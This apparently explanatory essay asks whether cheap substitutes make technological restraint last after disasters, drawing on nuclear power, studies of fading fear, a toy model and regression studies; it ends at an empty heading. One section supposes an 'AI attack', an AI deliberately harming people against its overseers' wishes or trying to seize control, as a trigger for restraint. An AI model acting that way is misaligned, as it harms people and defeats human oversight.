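# Does a technology's value, and the lack of a substitute, predict whether restraint after a disaster lasts?

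## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

Technological restraint is a decision by a state, a firm or a profession not to build, use or extend a technology when it could. Such decisions often follow disasters. The accidents at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 set back nuclear power for decades in some countries and hardly at all in others. One economic explanation of why some of these limits last is that a technology is easy to give up when something else does the job almost as cheaply. This explanation interests people who study the risks of artificial intelligence because, if it is right, limits on AI might not last once the shock that produced them has faded.

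The explanation starts from a contrast between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Italy ended its nuclear power programme in 1990, followed by Kazakhstan (1999), Lithuania (2009), Germany (2023) and Taiwan (2025), according to the Australian news site RenewEconomy, which draws on the World Nuclear Industry Status Report. Nuclear weapons look far more entrenched. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI reported in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that nine states held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and that all nine continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025. Electricity can also come from coal, gas and falling water, but nuclear warheads have no substitute.

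The contrast is rougher than it sounds, since 31 countries were still running nuclear plants at the start of 2026, but it suggests a general, testable claim: the more people give up by abstaining from a technology, the sooner their restraint tends to erode. This allows for cases in which people give up a lot and restraint still lasts a long time, as long as restraint lasts longer on the whole when they give up less.

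### The terms

The *cost of abstaining* is what an actor gives up by not using a technology, measured as the technology's value minus the value of the best available substitute. Suppose a reactor would bring a country net benefits of €500 million a year, and a gas plant of the same size would bring €450 million. Doing without the reactor then costs €50 million a year. If gas prices rise and the gas plant's net benefits fall to €200 million, doing without the reactor costs €300 million a year, even though the reactor's value has not changed.

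A *substitute* is another way of getting what the technology provides. Its cost, its quality and how soon it is available all matter. An existing gas plant is a good substitute for a reactor, but a wind farm that will open in ten years can't supply power this winter, however cheap its power turns out to be.

*Onset* is the moment at which an actor adopts restraint, and *durability* is how long the restraint then stays in force and in practice. A ban that everybody ignores therefore isn't durable, even if it is never repealed. In Austria, the onset was the 1978 referendum in which people voted against nuclear power, and the ban has now lasted more than 47 years.

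*Erosion* is the weakening of restraint by repeal, exemption, non-enforcement or evasion. For example, *More countries are turning to nuclear power* (Leicester, Corbet and Bonaparte, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Belgium last year repealed a law that required its reactors to close. A pause that ends because its stated condition has been met doesn't count as erosion, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Japan has restarted 15 reactors after reviewing the lessons of Fukushima. Whether that is erosion depends on whether the review could have prevented the restarts or just made them look respectable.

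The claim can be tested only if researchers can measure the loss from giving up a technology without first looking at how long the restraint lasted. Otherwise they could call the loss small whenever restraint lasted and large whenever it ended, and no case could count against the claim. Fuel prices and import bills are fairly safe measures. "Strategic value" is much less safe, since people tend to assign it when they already know the outcome.

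### Why starting and lasting need separate explanations

A government's reasons for adopting restraint after a disaster may differ from its reasons for keeping it. In the weeks after an accident, the danger is vivid, the cost of closure is still mostly a forecast, and a politician who promises closure may gain votes. Years later, many people are less afraid, and the cost shows up in electricity prices. A country could therefore adopt restraint without considering substitutes, then keep or drop it largely because of whether it has them.

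Some statistical evidence supports this split. In *Challenges in nuclear energy adoption*, Kim, Yasmine and colleagues (2023) studied 51 countries that had wanted nuclear power at some point but had no working plant by 2020. They coded each country's record year by year, from 1960 to 2020, in two ways. If a country became interested in 1980, dropped its plans in 1985 and took them up again in 2000, they marked only 1985, the year of the decision, in one analysis and the whole period from 1985 until interest returned in the other. They then examined which conditions were associated with the marked years.

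Major accidents mattered in both analyses, but the other results differed. A change of national leader roughly doubled the odds that a country would drop its plans in a given year, but showed no clear link with staying out. Countries were less likely to be staying out when oil was expensive, when their electricity output was growing by more than 10% a year, or when they imported over a quarter of their energy, but none of these conditions had a detectable effect on the decision to drop the plans.

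Expensive oil and heavy imports are reasonable proxies for how much a country loses by abstaining, so this is roughly the pattern one would expect if the claim were true. But the support is weaker than it looks. The analysis of the long stretches compares years of abstention with all other years, including those before the country dropped its plans, so it measures whether a country was abstaining, not directly how quickly it returned. Decision years are also much rarer than years of abstention, so a real effect of energy prices on onset is easier to miss. And all 51 countries were newcomers, and not building a reactor is a different choice from closing one that already supplies a city.

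Restraint can also last for reasons that have little to do with substitutes. Germany switched off its last three reactors in 2023, and the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, regrets it. He nonetheless calls the decision irreversible because, as Leicester and colleagues report, the plant operators told him that demolition was too far along. If the reactor option has lost its value because reviving it would now be so expensive, then restraint itself has changed the cost of abstaining, which was supposed to explain why restraint lasts.

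### Irreplaceable technologies, norms and forgotten cases

The bluntest version of the economic argument comes from people with a commercial stake in it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company dedicated to "the full automation of the economy" (quoted in *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's reply rejecting the company's determinism). *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, and ends by inviting software engineers to apply for a job. The company benefits if readers conclude that resistance is pointless, though this doesn't refute the argument.

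Barnett and colleagues infer from simultaneous inventions that technologies appear once their prerequisites exist. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that societies turned away from nuclear power, but argue that a technology is easy to constrain when ready substitutes "work about as well for nearly as cheap". They think the true test is a technology with unique capabilities, and their example is nuclear weapons. Their other examples of failed restraint are Catholic monarchies' attempts to control the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

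Proponents of the claim acknowledge that human cloning is a difficult case for it. They argue that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, so one generation of abstention proves little. They may well be right, but this adds a condition to the claim. Restraint is now expected to fail only if a technology is valuable, hard to replace *and* quick to bring benefits. The new condition is reasonable, since a benefit a century away is worth little to a government facing an election. But it was added to deal with a counterexample, and it would be more convincing if it also predicted something new.

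Simultaneous invention is weaker evidence for the essay's claim than its opening suggests. It bears on whether somebody will discover a technology, but reactors had already been invented when Italy closed its own. The essay's evidence about restraint is its list of failed controls, a handful of cases that the authors picked themselves.

Their conclusion is also narrower than the title. Barnett and colleagues hold that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail where it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, but they allow that delay or regulation may be possible. They don't say how long a delay could last, and someone deciding what to do after a disaster mostly needs to know whether it would be closer to six months or thirty years. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from a self-described technodeterminist, grants that societies mostly follow their incentives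 but insists that the length of the delay matters, because a society can resist those incentives for a very long time, as the Amish have. A forecast that restraint will fail can also contribute to that failure, because the belief that transformative AI is coming creates pressure to get there first, as *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out.

A different account emphasizes what people regard as acceptable. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, has collected cases of "resisted technological temptations". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as situations in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of concerns about harms that wouldn't directly affect that actor. The group wants to find out when such concerns can overcome large, concrete incentives. Jeffrey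 Heninger carried out the first case studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), which summarizes those studies, puts the value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. If value alone decided whether a technology was pursued, someone should have pursued these. The summary suggests that social norms were a large part of what stopped them, especially where enforceable regulation backed the norms up. A company that defied medical ethics to test a vaccine, for example, would risk its survival as well as a fine. Disasters also play a part, since opponents of a technology still cite them decades later. The summary leaves open whether the memory of a disaster keeps a norm alive or only gives an argument to people who would have objected anyway.

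If norms sustain restraint, it might last a long time even as abstaining becomes more expensive. But AI Impacts' biggest doubt is economic. Society might have gained a trillion dollars from one of these technologies without any single firm or government being able to collect more than a small fraction of it. The part that a particular actor can collect is the *capturable value*, and it is a better guide to temptation than the total. A drug company that brings a vaccine forward by a month saves many lives but may sell no more doses than it would have anyway. So on the summary's figures, the temptation in these cases may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, and people whose restraint looks heroic may have given up little. The author expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which makes these cases weaker evidence that restraint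 would last for AI.

Matthijs Maas, who works on AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, that restraint on strategically promising technologies is more common than people suppose. He says people underestimate it because they remember weapons that states built and treaties that failed more readily than weapons that nobody built. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, Edward Teller's idea for a ten-gigaton bomb, and radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. He also notes that states gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, which somewhat weakens the opening contrast between reactors and bombs.

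In a later comment on his survey, Maas put the number of candidate cases at about 160 and said that many needed much more analysis. One that does is the decline of the electric car after the 1900s. He attributes it to a cultural preference for petrol engines, but the batteries of the time are an obvious alternative explanation, and rejecting an inferior product isn't restraint. Maas acknowledges that some actors dropped a technology because they thought it wouldn't work or would duplicate something they had, while in a few cases they seem to have acted on real worries about risk, treaties or public pressure. Many of his examples are also plans that were never carried out, so they are better evidence of how restraint begins than of whether it lasts once people know what they are missing.

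The historical lists share a weakness: each side looked for its own kind of case. Barnett and colleagues mostly list controls that failed, while AI Impacts and Maas set out to find technologies that people passed up. We can't tell from either kind of list how often restraint succeeds, let alone how its duration relates to what people give up by abstaining. That would require choosing cases without regard to how they ended and measuring what people gave up in each.

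### Restraint after an AI attack

An *AI attack* means serious deliberate harm that an AI system carries out against the wishes of those responsible for it, including a failed attempt to seize control. The term excludes crimes in which people use AI as a tool, such as a gang directing a model to break into a bank, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading a junction.

Maas mentions several degrees of restraint on AI: slowing its progress, halting it until there is overwhelming evidence that people can control advanced systems, and permanently giving up certain forms of AI. After an attack, a government might halt the training of new frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability at the time. It might instead limit use, for instance by keeping AI systems out of power grids or requiring a person to approve their actions. Or it might ban a kind of system,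 such as agents that operate for long periods without supervision.

People would lose much more under some of these measures than others. During a halt to training, everyone would keep the existing models, which are a fair substitute for slightly better ones. The loss would start small and grow as more improvements were forgone. Limits on use would make people rely on human labour and older software, so the loss would depend on how much work had already moved to AI and whether anyone still remembered how to do it. A ban on autonomous agents would leave AI tools that assist human workers. Barnett and colleagues deny that such tools are an adequate substitute, and on their view the pressure to cheat would be greatest under this ban.

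A country that halts AI alone may also lose ground that it would keep if its rivals halted too, because part of AI's worth to a state or a company is *relative value*, the advantage it gives over rivals who lack it. Whether the end of a halt counts as erosion depends on the halt's terms. A halt "until the cause of the attack is understood and fixed" can end as planned without having eroded, provided that somebody other than the companies waiting to resume judges whether the condition has been met.

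## Why would cheap substitutes make restraint last?

In the simplest account, restraint ends when the yearly cost of going without the technology outweighs the fear left from the disaster. A cheap substitute keeps that cost low, so fear has to fall much further before anyone has a reason to end the restraint.

In his classic paper *Up and down with ecology*, Anthony Downs (1972) argued that Americans' concern about domestic problems usually goes through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first only some experts and interest groups worry. Then dramatic events alarm the public, and people feel confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. Next they realise how much a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of people. Cars cause smog, for example, but they also let people get around. In the fourth stage people feel discouraged,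 threatened or bored, and another issue catches their attention. After that the problem attracts only occasional interest, though the agencies and programmes that the government set up during the alarm almost always survive.

On this account, people lose interest partly because they have learned how much they would have to give up. If so, a cheap substitute both reduces what they give up by abstaining and gives them less reason to put the danger out of their minds. Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, and whose causes benefit most people or a powerful few. A reactor accident fits this fairly well. A disaster that hurt nearly everybody might hold people's attention for longer.

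### How quickly does fear fade?

Attention fades within days. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) found that the use of hurricane hashtags fell by half in 1.3 days on average, though for some storms, such as Sandy, a slower decline over several weeks followed. But people can stop talking about a danger and still want protection from it. *Environment an enduring concern*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, describes a review of a decade of American polls, which found that pollution had largely dropped off people's lists of the country's biggest problems but support for environmental protection had lasted.

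People's purchases are a better guide to their fear than their posts. Flood insurance is especially useful because American premiums don't go up after a flood, so a change in purchases mostly reflects a change in beliefs. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that insurance take-up in flooded communities rose by 9% and then steadily declined, until after nine years he could no longer detect an effect. Most communities had decades of flood records, so a new flood should have taught residents little. Gallagher suggests that take-up rose anyway because residents had forgotten earlier floods, or because newcomers had never experienced them. Take-up also rose, by a third as much, in unflooded communities that shared a television market with flooded ones, so people can apparently become afraid of a disaster they only saw on the news.

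Other insurance figures suggest that the effect fades faster. Resources' *Buying flood insurance after the hurricane* reports a rise of just over 7% that was gone three years after the storm. Some of that rise may not reflect fear, because people in high-risk areas who receive federal disaster aid have to buy insurance. In *Policy tenure under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2012), the median new policy lasted only two to four years.

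Surveys and historical records suggest a slower decline. *The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters* (Barendrecht, Viglione and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier estimates that awareness of flood risk halves in seven to ten years. When the researchers fitted their own model to two centuries of data from Dresden, they got 17 years for awareness and 34.5 years for precautions such as flood-proofing a house. They built the assumption that precautions outlast awareness into the model, so the result is not evidence for it, and they had survey figures on awareness from only four points in time, all since 2002. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) examined 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries. For about a generation after an extreme flood, people founded new settlements in safer places, but the next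 generation moved closer to the river again.

Fear doesn't always spike after a disaster and then fade. *Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does* (Bellaver, Costantini and colleagues, 2025) examines about 550,000 Italian home purchases. A huge flood in Emilia-Romagna in 2023 had no detectable effect on the prices of nearby at-risk homes that stayed dry. But in the regions that flooded most often, at-risk homes sold for up to 4% less than safer ones. So a series of moderate accidents might sustain caution better than a single large one. Reminders may also help. Only one of 16 major European floods in 1342 and 1343 stayed in public memory, and *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* suggests it may have been remembered because people put up flood marks and plaques on well-known buildings.

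Fear can also fall because people have protected themselves. Wong-Parodi, Relihan and Garfin (2024) surveyed 2,774 residents of Texas and Florida between 2017 and 2022 for *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior*. On average, residents put the chance of storm damage or injury at 12.6 to 16.4% in stormy periods and 9.4% in a quiet one, and those who took more precautions came to feel safer. This makes fear hard to measure after a country closes its reactors. Fewer people will worry about an accident when no reactors are nearby, but a plan to build one might revive the fear.

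The estimates range from a few years to a generation, and they all concern natural hazards. Fear of a technology may fade at a different pace, because people can blame a company for the disaster and governments can ban the technology.

### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how fading fear and the cost of abstaining interact. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let F(t) be the amount per year that a country would give up to avoid the feared harm, *t* years after the disaster. Let G(t) be the yearly cost of abstaining, in the same units. Suppose that fear shrinks at a constant rate *k* and the cost grows at a constant rate *g*:

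F(t) = F₀·e^(−kt)

G(t) = G₀·e^(gt)

F₀ and G₀ are the values just after the disaster. Restraint ends when the cost catches up with the fear. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives

t* = ln(F₀/G₀) / (k + g)

Suppose fear starts at 100 and halves every five years, which means that *k* is 0.139. Here are three possible costs:

| Cost in the first year | Growth of the cost | How long restraint lasts | Fear left when it ends |
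|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 16.6 years | 10 |
| 50 | none | 5 years | 50 |
| 10 | doubles every year (g = 0.693) | 2.8 years | 68 |

Making the starting cost of abstaining five times as high shortens restraint from 16.6 years to 5. A low starting cost that doubles every year shortens it to 2.8 years. Growth in the cost can matter more than its starting level, and restraint can end while people are still about two-thirds as frightened as they were at the beginning. A politician who sees low costs and strong public support in the first year could easily overestimate how long restraint will last.

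But the cost would have to rise by about 38% a year to shorten restraint as much as the fivefold higher starting cost does. Growth of 5% a year would only shorten restraint from 16.6 years to 12.3. We would need evidence from outside the model to know whether AI's value is growing fast enough for this to matter.

The size of the disaster matters less than one might expect. A disaster that frightens people twice as much adds five years of restraint, the time fear takes to halve, if the cost of restraint is constant, but only ten months if that cost doubles every year.

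How fast fear fades matters a lot when abstaining costs little and hardly at all when the cost is rising fast. Slowing the fading to Dresden's half-life of 17 years would extend restraint from 16.6 years to 56 if the cost stayed at 10, but only from 2.8 years to 3.1 if the cost doubled every year.

Fear may not decline at a constant rate either. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) describes how Wikipedia page views for an event fall exponentially for ten or eleven days, then follow a power law, so each further halving takes longer than the one before. Page views over weeks are very different from fear over decades. But if the decline in fear slowed in a similar way, restraint could last much longer than the formula implies where substitutes are cheap. If fear followed 100/(1 + t/5), it would still halve in the first five years but would take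 45 years to fall to 10.

### How good does a substitute have to be?

Energy economists use the idea of a *backstop technology*. *Advanced Technologies in Energy-Economy Models for Climate Change Assessment* (Morris, Reilly and Chen, 2019) traces it to William Nordhaus, who in 1979 described a perfect substitute for fossil energy, available at a fixed cost for each additional unit. A backstop limits how much people can lose when something else becomes expensive or unavailable.

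Suppose reactors produce electricity for €60 per megawatt-hour, gas plants produce it for €70, and some other source could supply any amount for €90. Abstaining from nuclear power then costs €10 per megawatt-hour. If the price of gas rises to €200, people switch to the other source, so the cost of abstaining stops at €30. Gas is a cheap substitute but not a backstop, because its price can rise. In the illustrative model, restraint ends after 2.8 years if its cost starts at 10 and doubles every year, but lasts 8.7 years if a backstop keeps the cost from exceeding 30. A more expensive substitute with a reliable price might therefore make restraint last longer than a cheap one whose price could rise sharply.

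In practice, if everyone suddenly wants the substitute, its producers run short of trained workers and suitable sites, and Morris and colleagues expect its price to rise until the industry has grown. The cost of abstaining may then be highest in the first few years and fall later. If restraint makes substitutes improve faster, *g* could even be negative.

Most substitutes are imperfect, and economists measure how imperfect with the *elasticity of substitution*. It is the percentage change in how much people use of one thing relative to another when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity between coal and gas is 3 and coal becomes 1% more expensive relative to gas, people will use about 3% less coal per unit of gas. The elasticity is zero for things people need in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and infinite for perfect substitutes.

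*Innovation-Led Transitions in Energy Supply* (Lemoine, 2017) uses the standard formula for combining types of energy. In that formula, an economy that loses one source still has useful energy only if the elasticity of substitution between the sources is above 1. Suppose two equally important sources supply 100 units each and together give an economy 100 units of useful energy. If one disappears and nobody expands the other, the economy keeps 50 units if the sources are perfect substitutes, 25 if the elasticity is 2, and none if it is 1 or less. Lemoine assumes an elasticity above 1 between types of energy, so gas can replace coal. But he puts the elasticity between an energy resource and the machines that use it at about 0.4, so even a better steam engine still needs fuel.

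A ban is a much larger change than the price movements economists usually use to estimate elasticities. People may easily replace the first tenth of their nuclear electricity with gas but struggle to replace the last tenth.

### What the model leaves out

In the illustration, restraint ends automatically on the day its cost exceeds people's fear. In practice somebody has to repeal it, which takes time, votes and political favours. Suppose repeal is worthwhile only if the yearly cost of abstaining exceeds the remaining fear by at least 10. If the cost stays at 10, restraint never ends, even after the fear has almost gone. If the cost doubles every year, the same obstacle delays the end by about two months. Cheap substitutes may make restraint last mainly by keeping the gain from repeal too small for anyone to pursue it.

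Some evidence suggests that what governments create during an alarm outlasts it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea by counting 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. In defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport, organisational activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Peters and Hogwood stress that it matters when people discover the costs, because an agency that already exists by then has staff and clients who will defend it. However, an agency can survive while its rules become weaker, so the count is better evidence about whether institutions persist than about whether restraint does.

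How long restraint lasts also depends on who loses from it, since the people who could push for repeal may consider only the value they can capture. If a society loses 50 a year but those people would collect only 5, the model gives 21.6 years of restraint instead of 5 years. AI Impacts notes that much of the benefit of building more nuclear plants would be better public health, which a power company can't sell. But the group also thinks that switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and governments do sometimes spend money on diffuse benefits, for example by funding obesity research. Diffuse value therefore creates some pressure for repeal, but less than capturable value does. Producers of substitutes can profit from the restraint and may lobby to keep it.

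One country's restraint can depend on another's when a technology is worth more to a country whose rival is using it. Suppose two rivals each give up 10 a year while both abstain, but a country gives up 50 a year if it keeps abstaining after its rival has resumed. Each country's fear starts at 100, and it resumes when its fear falls below what it is giving up. Fear halves every five years in the first country and every two years in the second. The second resumes after 6.6 years. The first would otherwise have held out for 16.6 years, but its fear has fallen to 40 and it now gives up 50 a year, so it resumes too. Restraint in both countries therefore lasts only as long as it does in the one that loses its fear sooner. A treaty could change this if it made the consequences of resuming alone severe enough, but each country would have to be able to check what the other was doing.

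Investments that a country can't recover discourage it from giving up a technology, and also from returning to one it has replaced. Morris and colleagues point out that owners keep an old technology running as long as it covers its running costs, because they have already paid to build it. A country with working reactors therefore gives up more by closing them than a similar country gives up by never building any. But once the first country has replaced its reactors with gas plants, the gas plants are the investment it can't recover. It also loses the ability to build reactors as its engineers retire. Morris and colleagues assume that the capacity to build a technology declines by 5% a year without new investment, which would halve it in 13 or 14 years.

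Finally, the people who decide whether to relax restraint may weigh its drawbacks differently from the public. People blame regulators when something they approved goes wrong, but give them little credit when it goes well, and rarely hold them responsible for the benefits lost when they refuse something. AI Impacts says this is one reason regulators can block technologies worth billions of dollars. It estimates that safety oversight has made nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build in the United States. This imbalance probably does most to make restraint last when the public can't easily see what it is losing, because ministers can overrule regulators or change the law, and voters do blame ministers for electricity bills.

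### Which observations would count against it?

With this many additions, the model could explain almost any outcome, so researchers would have to measure both the cost and the additions before they look at how long restraint lasted. For instance, they could rank how hard a ban is to repeal by whether it is in a constitution, an ordinary law or a minister's decision.

The clearest evidence against the model would come from countries that adopted similar restraint after the same disaster but faced different costs. If restraint lasted just as long where it cost more, cheap substitutes would not explain why it lasts. The timing of repeal also tests the model. In the model, restraint can end without a price shock once fear has faded far enough, but a large and lasting rise in its cost should end it sooner. If governments usually kept restraint through such rises and repealed it when prices were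 flat and polls showed no decline in fear, something else, such as party politics, would be driving their decisions.

Norms are harder to separate from fear. Suppose people no longer expect an accident, and repeal would be easy and profitable, but they still consider the technology unacceptable. If restraint often lasted for decades under those conditions, the norms that AI Impacts emphasizes would explain it better than a balance between fear and cost. To test this, pollsters would have to ask separately whether people think a technology is dangerous and whether they think it is wrong, and repeat both questions for many years after a disaster.

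## Did countries with abundant fossil fuels hold back from nuclear power longer?

Many countries reacted to the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but some gave up more than others by going without reactors. A country with its own coal or gas can burn that instead, while one that imports most of its fuel has to pay what its suppliers charge. If cheap substitutes make restraint last, countries rich in fossil fuels should have stayed out of nuclear power longer.

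They probably did, but the evidence is indirect. Energy importers have been more likely to build a first reactor and less likely to leave their nuclear plans unrealized. However, the main studies don't compare how long restraint lasted in countries with large and small reserves, and the one result that links reserves directly to the slowdown after Chernobyl is missing from a later draft of the same research.

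### Newcomers that shelved their plans

Kim and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. Their study of 51 newcomers separates the decision to drop nuclear plans from the years of staying out. It uses logistic regression on up to 1,573 observations, each covering one country in one year, to estimate how various conditions changed the odds of each outcome.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. A logistic regression coefficient is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. The coefficient for heavy energy imports was −0.741, and e^−0.741 is 0.48, so heavy imports roughly halved the odds that a country was staying out.

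Kim and colleagues ran the analysis with and without an allowance for lasting differences between countries. With the allowance, they compare each country only with itself in other years, whereas without it they also compare different countries, such as Kenya and Norway. The table shows how many times higher or lower the odds were under each condition, first without the allowance and then with it. Both versions in the table include the energy variables and cover 1,051 country-years.

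| Condition | Odds of dropping the plans that year | Odds of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Major accident that year or in the two years before | 3.0 / 3.1 | 1.5 / 2.0 |
| Change of national leader | 1.8 (not significant) / 2.3 | no clear effect |
| Electricity output up by more than 10% in a year | no clear effect | 0.62 / 0.58 |
| Net energy imports above 25% of use | no clear effect | 0.48 / 0.03 |
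| Oil price $10 a barrel higher | no clear effect | 0.87 / 0.79 |
| Oil rents above 10% of GDP | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| More renewable electricity | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The table's oil figures assume that Kim and colleagues measured the oil price in dollars per barrel. Their original coefficients are −0.014 and −0.023 for each unit of the oil price, but they don't give the unit. They took the price from a series that starts in 1861, which suggests dollars per barrel. They also don't say whether they adjusted the price for inflation.

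If a country has a 50% chance of staying out of nuclear power in a given year and the price of oil rises by $30 a barrel, that chance falls to 40% on one estimate and 33% on the other. If the country instead starts to import more than a quarter of its energy, the chance falls to 32%, or to under 3% when each country is compared only with itself over time. That last figure seems doubtful.

This estimate comes entirely from countries that crossed the 25% threshold during the period, and the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from about two-thirds to more than 99%.

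The oil result is weaker than its statistical significance suggests. Every country faces the same world price, so the 1,051 country-years contain at most 50 or so different oil prices, and anything else that changed worldwide at the same time can be mistaken for an effect of oil. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, the year of Chernobyl, and stayed low through most of the 1990s. Kim and colleagues count an accident as having an influence for only three years. If fear of reactors was still keeping countries from nuclear power in 1993, its effect would be wrongly attributed to low oil prices. Imports are better evidence because they differ from country to country.

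Successive years of one suspension aren't independent either. A country that shelves its plans for 15 years counts as 15 observations of abstention, although it may have made only one decision. Kim and colleagues mention no correction for this, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report.

The data include few years in which a country decided to drop its plans, so the study could have missed a modest effect of energy conditions on that decision. It would probably have detected an effect of imports as large as their effect on staying out, since an effect of that size falls outside the margin of error for the decision. But after a country drops its plans, the study codes the years until it revives them as years in which it did not drop them, even though it had none left to drop. If energy was cheap in those years, this coding makes cheap energy look less connected with the decision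 than it was.

The last two rows are the most awkward for the claim about substitutes. Oil wealth and renewable electricity are the study's only direct measures of what a country could use instead of reactors, and neither has a clear effect. Both are poor measures, though. Few countries generate most of their electricity from oil, and Kim and colleagues count renewable electricity in kilowatt-hours rather than as a share of supply, so a big country with a few dams can score higher than a small one that gets most of its electricity from dams. They don't measure coal or gas reserves. They note that Austria and Norway, which have persistently stayed out of nuclear power, rely on hydropower, but two countries are too few to show that substitutes matter.

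The word "suspension" also covers very different commitments, and a government gives up almost nothing by postponing a plan it was never likely to carry out. Malaysia announced a halt or deferral in 2011, 2013, 2016 and 2018, while Austria banned nuclear power after a referendum.

### Countries that never started

Some countries with abundant fossil fuels may never have wanted reactors enough for going without them to count as restraint. Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (*Failing the formative phase*, 2021) studied 79 countries that had expressed interest in nuclear power and had a grid large enough for a plant. They examined when, between 1950 and 2018, each country connected its first sizeable commercial reactor.

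Rapid growth in electricity demand (more than 2 terawatt-hours a year) raised the odds of a first reactor more than tenfold. Countries that imported over a quarter of the fuel for their power stations had about three times the odds of other countries. Larger economies were also more likely to start, and countries with liberalised electricity markets were less likely to. By the 1980s nearly every rich Western country and Soviet ally with fast-growing demand had nuclear power. The exceptions were Turkey, which was politically unstable, and fossil fuel exporters such as Australia and Norway.

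Only China, Pakistan and Romania connected a first sizeable reactor between 1990 and 2010. Brutschin and colleagues conclude that nuclear power stopped spreading because the countries that needed reactors and could afford them already had them, and that the accidents played only a minor part.

That seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that accidents roughly tripled the odds of dropping a plan. Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Brutschin and colleagues also flag the three years after an accident, but their main analysis dates a country's entry from the day its reactor joins the grid, and reactors usually take longer than three years to build. A government that cancelled a project in 1987 because of Chernobyl might otherwise have opened the plant in 1997, long after the flagged years. Their method is therefore good at detecting the influence of slow-moving conditions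 such as imports, but it is likely to miss a cancelled order.

The measure of competing technologies has a similar problem. It uses the worldwide shares of gas, wind and solar power, which are the same for every country in a given year, so it can't show whether a country with cheap gas was less interested in reactors than a neighbour without it.

Abundant fossil fuels don't reliably keep countries from building nuclear power. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had large coal industries when they pioneered it. The United Arab Emirates, a major oil exporter, connected its first reactor to the grid in 2020. An exporter can have a good reason to build reactors, because it can sell abroad the oil and gas it doesn't burn at home.

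### France and Italy

France and Italy both depended heavily on imported fuel when oil prices soared in 1973, but they ended up at opposite extremes on nuclear power. The French government responded in 1974 with a plan to build reactors on a huge scale. By 1985 France had 43 reactors, second only to the United States in the data compiled for *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024). France kept them after Chernobyl.

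Italy built three nuclear plants between 1956 and 1964 and briefly ranked third in the world for nuclear capacity, according to *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (Baracca, Ferrari and Renzetti, 2017). Then a court convicted Felice Ippolito, the head of the country's nuclear commission, of administrative irregularities, and the programme stalled. Baracca and colleagues suspect that powerful foreign interests wanted Italy to remain dependent on imported energy, but they acknowledge that the causes of the scandal have never been fully clarified. Italy came to rely on oil and added only one more nuclear plant, at Caorso, which began commercial operation in 1981.

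In November 1987, the year after Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum. All four of Italy's reactors had already stopped, one of them in 1978. Together they had a capacity of 1,480 megawatts, about as much as one large modern reactor. Italy could replace that with fossil fuels and electricity from its neighbours, including nuclear electricity from France. If France had given up nuclear power, it would have had to replace most of its electricity supply.

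A country that imports nearly all its fuel can still lose little by giving up nuclear power if it has very few reactors. This fits the idea that restraint is easier when a country has less to lose. Import dependence is therefore a crude measure of how much a country would lose, since France and Italy look much alike by this measure.

But Italy gave up more than the four reactors it closed. It also imported fuel for decades when it could have built new plants, and its restraint still lasted. Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to revive nuclear power in 2008, a year of record oil prices, but a second referendum rejected the plan in 2011, after Fukushima had renewed the fear. It is hard to say whether this was one period of restraint or two. If Fukushima hadn't happened, Italy might have started building again about 21 years after the first vote, and people would now cite it as a country that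 ended its restraint when fuel became expensive. The government has since taken steps to reconsider nuclear power.

The referendums may also have made a difference. A French government could change its energy policy without a referendum, while an Italian government that wanted reactors had to overcome a popular vote. France and Italy differ in too many ways to say how much fuel, existing reactors and political institutions each contributed to the contrast.

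### Did Chernobyl cause the slowdown?

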